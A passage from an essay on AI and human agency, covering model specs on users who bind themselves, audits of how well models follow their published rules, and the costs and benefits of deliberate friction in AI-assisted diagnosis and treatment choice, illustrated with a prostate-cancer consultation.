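A harder case is a person who has told the model not to let him order sweets on impulse, and then asks for a chocolate cake. The model should check once whether he wants to make an exception, and order the cake if he says yes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Bratman's account of agency gives this objection some force, because a settled policy may reflect what a person wants better than a craving does. But if the model enforced the earlier rule despite a clear new instruction, it could easily be wrong about which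 one the person stands by. The blogger also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

Anthropic relies more on general judgement and less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, which is central to training its models, it asks Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and to care about their deeper interests rather than simply please them. These aims can conflict when an adult has decided on something that looks bad for her. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, Anthropic's usage policy adds a rule for businesses that use Claude. If Claude makes recommendations that affect someone's health or finances, a qualified human must be able to review them, and the person affected must know that AI was involved.

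OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. In early 2025 OpenAI began testing models with difficult prompts for each principle in an earlier Spec, and reported that compliance had improved but still needed substantial improvement. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues used an automated audit to check 16 models against AI developers' published rules, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found weak support for agency in many models.

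All these tests predate the current documents, so they can't show whether the new wording has changed anything. Outsiders also have trouble connecting the wording to the behaviour. The legal scholar Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, criticises Anthropic's document for containing little information about how the company uses it in training. For now, these documents are better evidence of what the companies want than of how their models will treat users.

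### When friction is worth its cost

The case against friction is serious. If a pathologist spends an extra 30 seconds recording her view on each of 200 slides a day, she loses 100 minutes that could have gone to other patients. If she then rejects good advice because she has already committed to her own view, some patients get the wrong diagnosis, and it would be hard to tell them that this was for the sake of her agency. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had copied every answer from the step-by-step version of GPT-4.

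Friction can also interfere with agency. A woman who has sensibly decided to leave routine matters to a machine may resent being made to think about them, and Raz's theory gives her some support. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at a workshop on AI in schools similarly said oversight can support teachers and students, but can also constrain them if it brings excessive monitoring or rigid procedures. They also noted that institutions under pressure to save money may prefer full automation.

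More is at stake than average accuracy. Someone has to notice when, for example, a new scanner makes the AI less accurate, and people who always defer to the AI will not. Friction also annoys doctors immediately, while its benefits may appear only years later, as skills they have kept. Companies that want satisfied users therefore have a reason to remove friction even where it works.

The conflict is sharpest over questions of fact on which the AI is more accurate than the person. For these questions, a hospital should probably use little friction on ordinary cases and rely on warnings, planted errors and practice on old cases. The conflict mostly disappears when the question is what a patient wants. Asking Joseph about his priorities takes time, but it can't make the AI's predictions less accurate. Friction is also easier to justify before an irreversible step, because a few days' delay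 does less harm than years of regret.

### The prostate consultation again

Suppose the 62-year-old man's hospital adopts these measures. The pathologist grades his biopsy as low-risk and records the grade before she sees the AI's label, which is "intermediate". The program also flags the slide's staining as unusual. She asks a colleague to grade the slide without seeing either grade, and the colleague calls it low-risk too. The report includes the disagreement and how they settled it.

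At home, before anyone has shown him a ranking, the man writes down what he is afraid of. His priorities are the same as Joseph's. At the appointment, his doctor goes through them with him and asks whether he has thought about what regular checks would be like for someone who worries.

The doctor has already listed the four treatments she would consider when she opens the program, which adds the drug trial forty miles away. It shows the chances of each outcome and the studies behind them, without ranking the options. It also shows that it has little evidence on implants and none yet on the trial.

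They wait until then to combine the chances with his points. Monitoring ranks first and surgery last, as they did for Joseph. The man wonders how the ranking would change if he feared the cancer more. If he gives 80 points to its spread and 10 to each side effect, external radiotherapy ranks first, but all four treatments score within a point of each other. He learns that his answer depends mainly on how well he can live with the risk of spread.

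He leans towards monitoring, but the doctor doesn't ask him to decide that day, and no box on the referral form is ticked. He talks to his wife and to the friend who had the operation. A week later he tells the doctor that he would rather accept a somewhat higher risk of the cancer spreading than probably lose his erections now, and that he would change his mind if a later biopsy showed a higher grade. The doctor writes this down so they can see at the tenth check whether he still thinks so.

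All this took a second pathologist's time and an extra appointment, and there is time for that with a slow-growing cancer. Dr Parker's patient with a clot in the lung could not have waited a week, but she could have told Dr Parker in less than a minute how much she dreaded another bleed.
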